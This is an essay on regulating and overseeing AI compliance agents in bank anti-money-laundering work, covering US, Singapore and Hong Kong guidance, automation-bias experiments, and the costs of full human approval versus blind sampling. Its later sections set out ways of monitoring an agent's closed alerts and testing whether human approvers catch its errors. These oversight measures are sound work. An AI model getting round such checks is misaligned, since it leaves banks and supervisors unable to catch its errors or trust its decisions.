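American banks no longer have specific guidance on overseeing compliance agents. From 2011 they validated their models under SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement explained how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced both with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for those through their own risk management. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reports that the regulators will issue a separate request for information on AI.

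The new guidance also excludes plain fixed rules. In a system like the one that monitored Bitcoin transactions, the guidance would cover the statistical models that produce the risk scores, but not the language model that writes the reasons, and probably not the override that accounted for nearly all the flags.

Even where it applies, the guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. A bank could usefully apply three of its ideas to an agent anyway:

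- "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get it changed;
- outcomes analysis, which compares what a model predicted with what happened;
- validation of products bought from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

Singapore has gone further. Its central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial firms and all AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS will also consult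 in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance.

The 2025 draft of these guidelines was closer to the measures described above than the American text was. It called for human oversight that accounts for "automation bias and decision fatigue", according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026). Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* adds that the draft called for tests on subgroups of customers and independent validation of high-risk AI. The final wording may differ. In July, MAS and a group of firms published a framework for safeguarding agents while they run, which Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes.

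In Hong Kong, banks must be able to explain how their models work, how they validate the results, and how they manage bias, drift and over-reliance. HKMA wants boards to see evidence that AI improves detection, and writes that "effectiveness — not volume of reporting — will define success". That is the right standard, but the first case study in the same document still puts volume first under "measurable outcomes", starting with the more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports that a global bank filed in 2025. It also credits the bank's AI with 60% fewer false positives and two to four times as much suspicious activity detected. These are better measures, but they still depend on what the bank considers suspicious.

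### Should a person approve every decision?

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard. People sometimes catch what software misses, but they also defer to it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

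An older experiment better matches the problem of closed alerts, where the danger is that the software raises no alarm. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with a generally reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out.

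Neither group was reviewing bank alerts, and a compliance officer has more time than a pilot. Both experiments still suggest that human approval is weakest in the cases the agent got wrong, which is where the bank needs it most. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Business Times, likewise argues that a human in the loop is not a sufficient control by itself in banks.

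Approving all 90,000 closures would also take 30,000 hours. If 900 of them are misses and the approvers, like the inexperienced radiologists, catch a fifth of the errors, they would find 180 misses, at about 167 hours each. A bank that instead checks 3,600 random and 3,600 targeted closures a year, without showing reviewers the verdict, needs 2,400 hours. It will find fewer misses, but it is more likely to notice that many share a cause, such as one bad instruction, and can then reopen every alert that the instruction affected.

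Approval makes more sense for filing reports and closing accounts, where the EU will require human involvement anyway. Banks make far fewer of these decisions, and a mistake harms a particular person straight away. The approver should record a decision before seeing the agent's, so that the approval is an independent check. The bank can then test approvers by planting some wrong recommendations in the queue, withdrawing them before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers reject. If they reject only 4 of 20, they are mostly signing whatever the agent recommends.

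### Who should answer for the agent's mistakes

Supervisors in Hong Kong and Singapore hold financial institutions accountable for the AI they use. Raymond Chan, who heads anti-money-laundering work at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, told a conference in 2026 that the authority would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused the problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). Singapore's guidelines also hold firms accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

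It seems right to hold the bank responsible for the agent, because the bank chooses it, writes its instructions, sets its targets and keeps the savings. Within the bank, responsibility should rest with the executive who decided what the agent may do alone and how to measure its performance. Blaming an analyst who approved 200 recommendations in a day would mainly teach analysts to escalate everything.

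A small credit union has no way to inspect a large AI company's model, but it can still run blind checks and matched cases because both need only the agent's decisions. Its contract should make the supplier pay if the supplier changes the model without notice or misstates its test results. The credit union would remain answerable to its supervisor, since otherwise it could get rid of its compliance duty by buying a product.

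Making banks responsible could still backfire if supervisors punish only the misses they hear about. A sample, like a detailed log, records the bank's mistakes, so banks would have a reason not to look for them. Supervisors would have to treat a bank clearly better if it finds its own misses, reopens the cases and files late than if it never looked. They could start by asking every bank that uses an agent for its latest blind sample, and by questioning the reviewers if several samples in a row show no errors.
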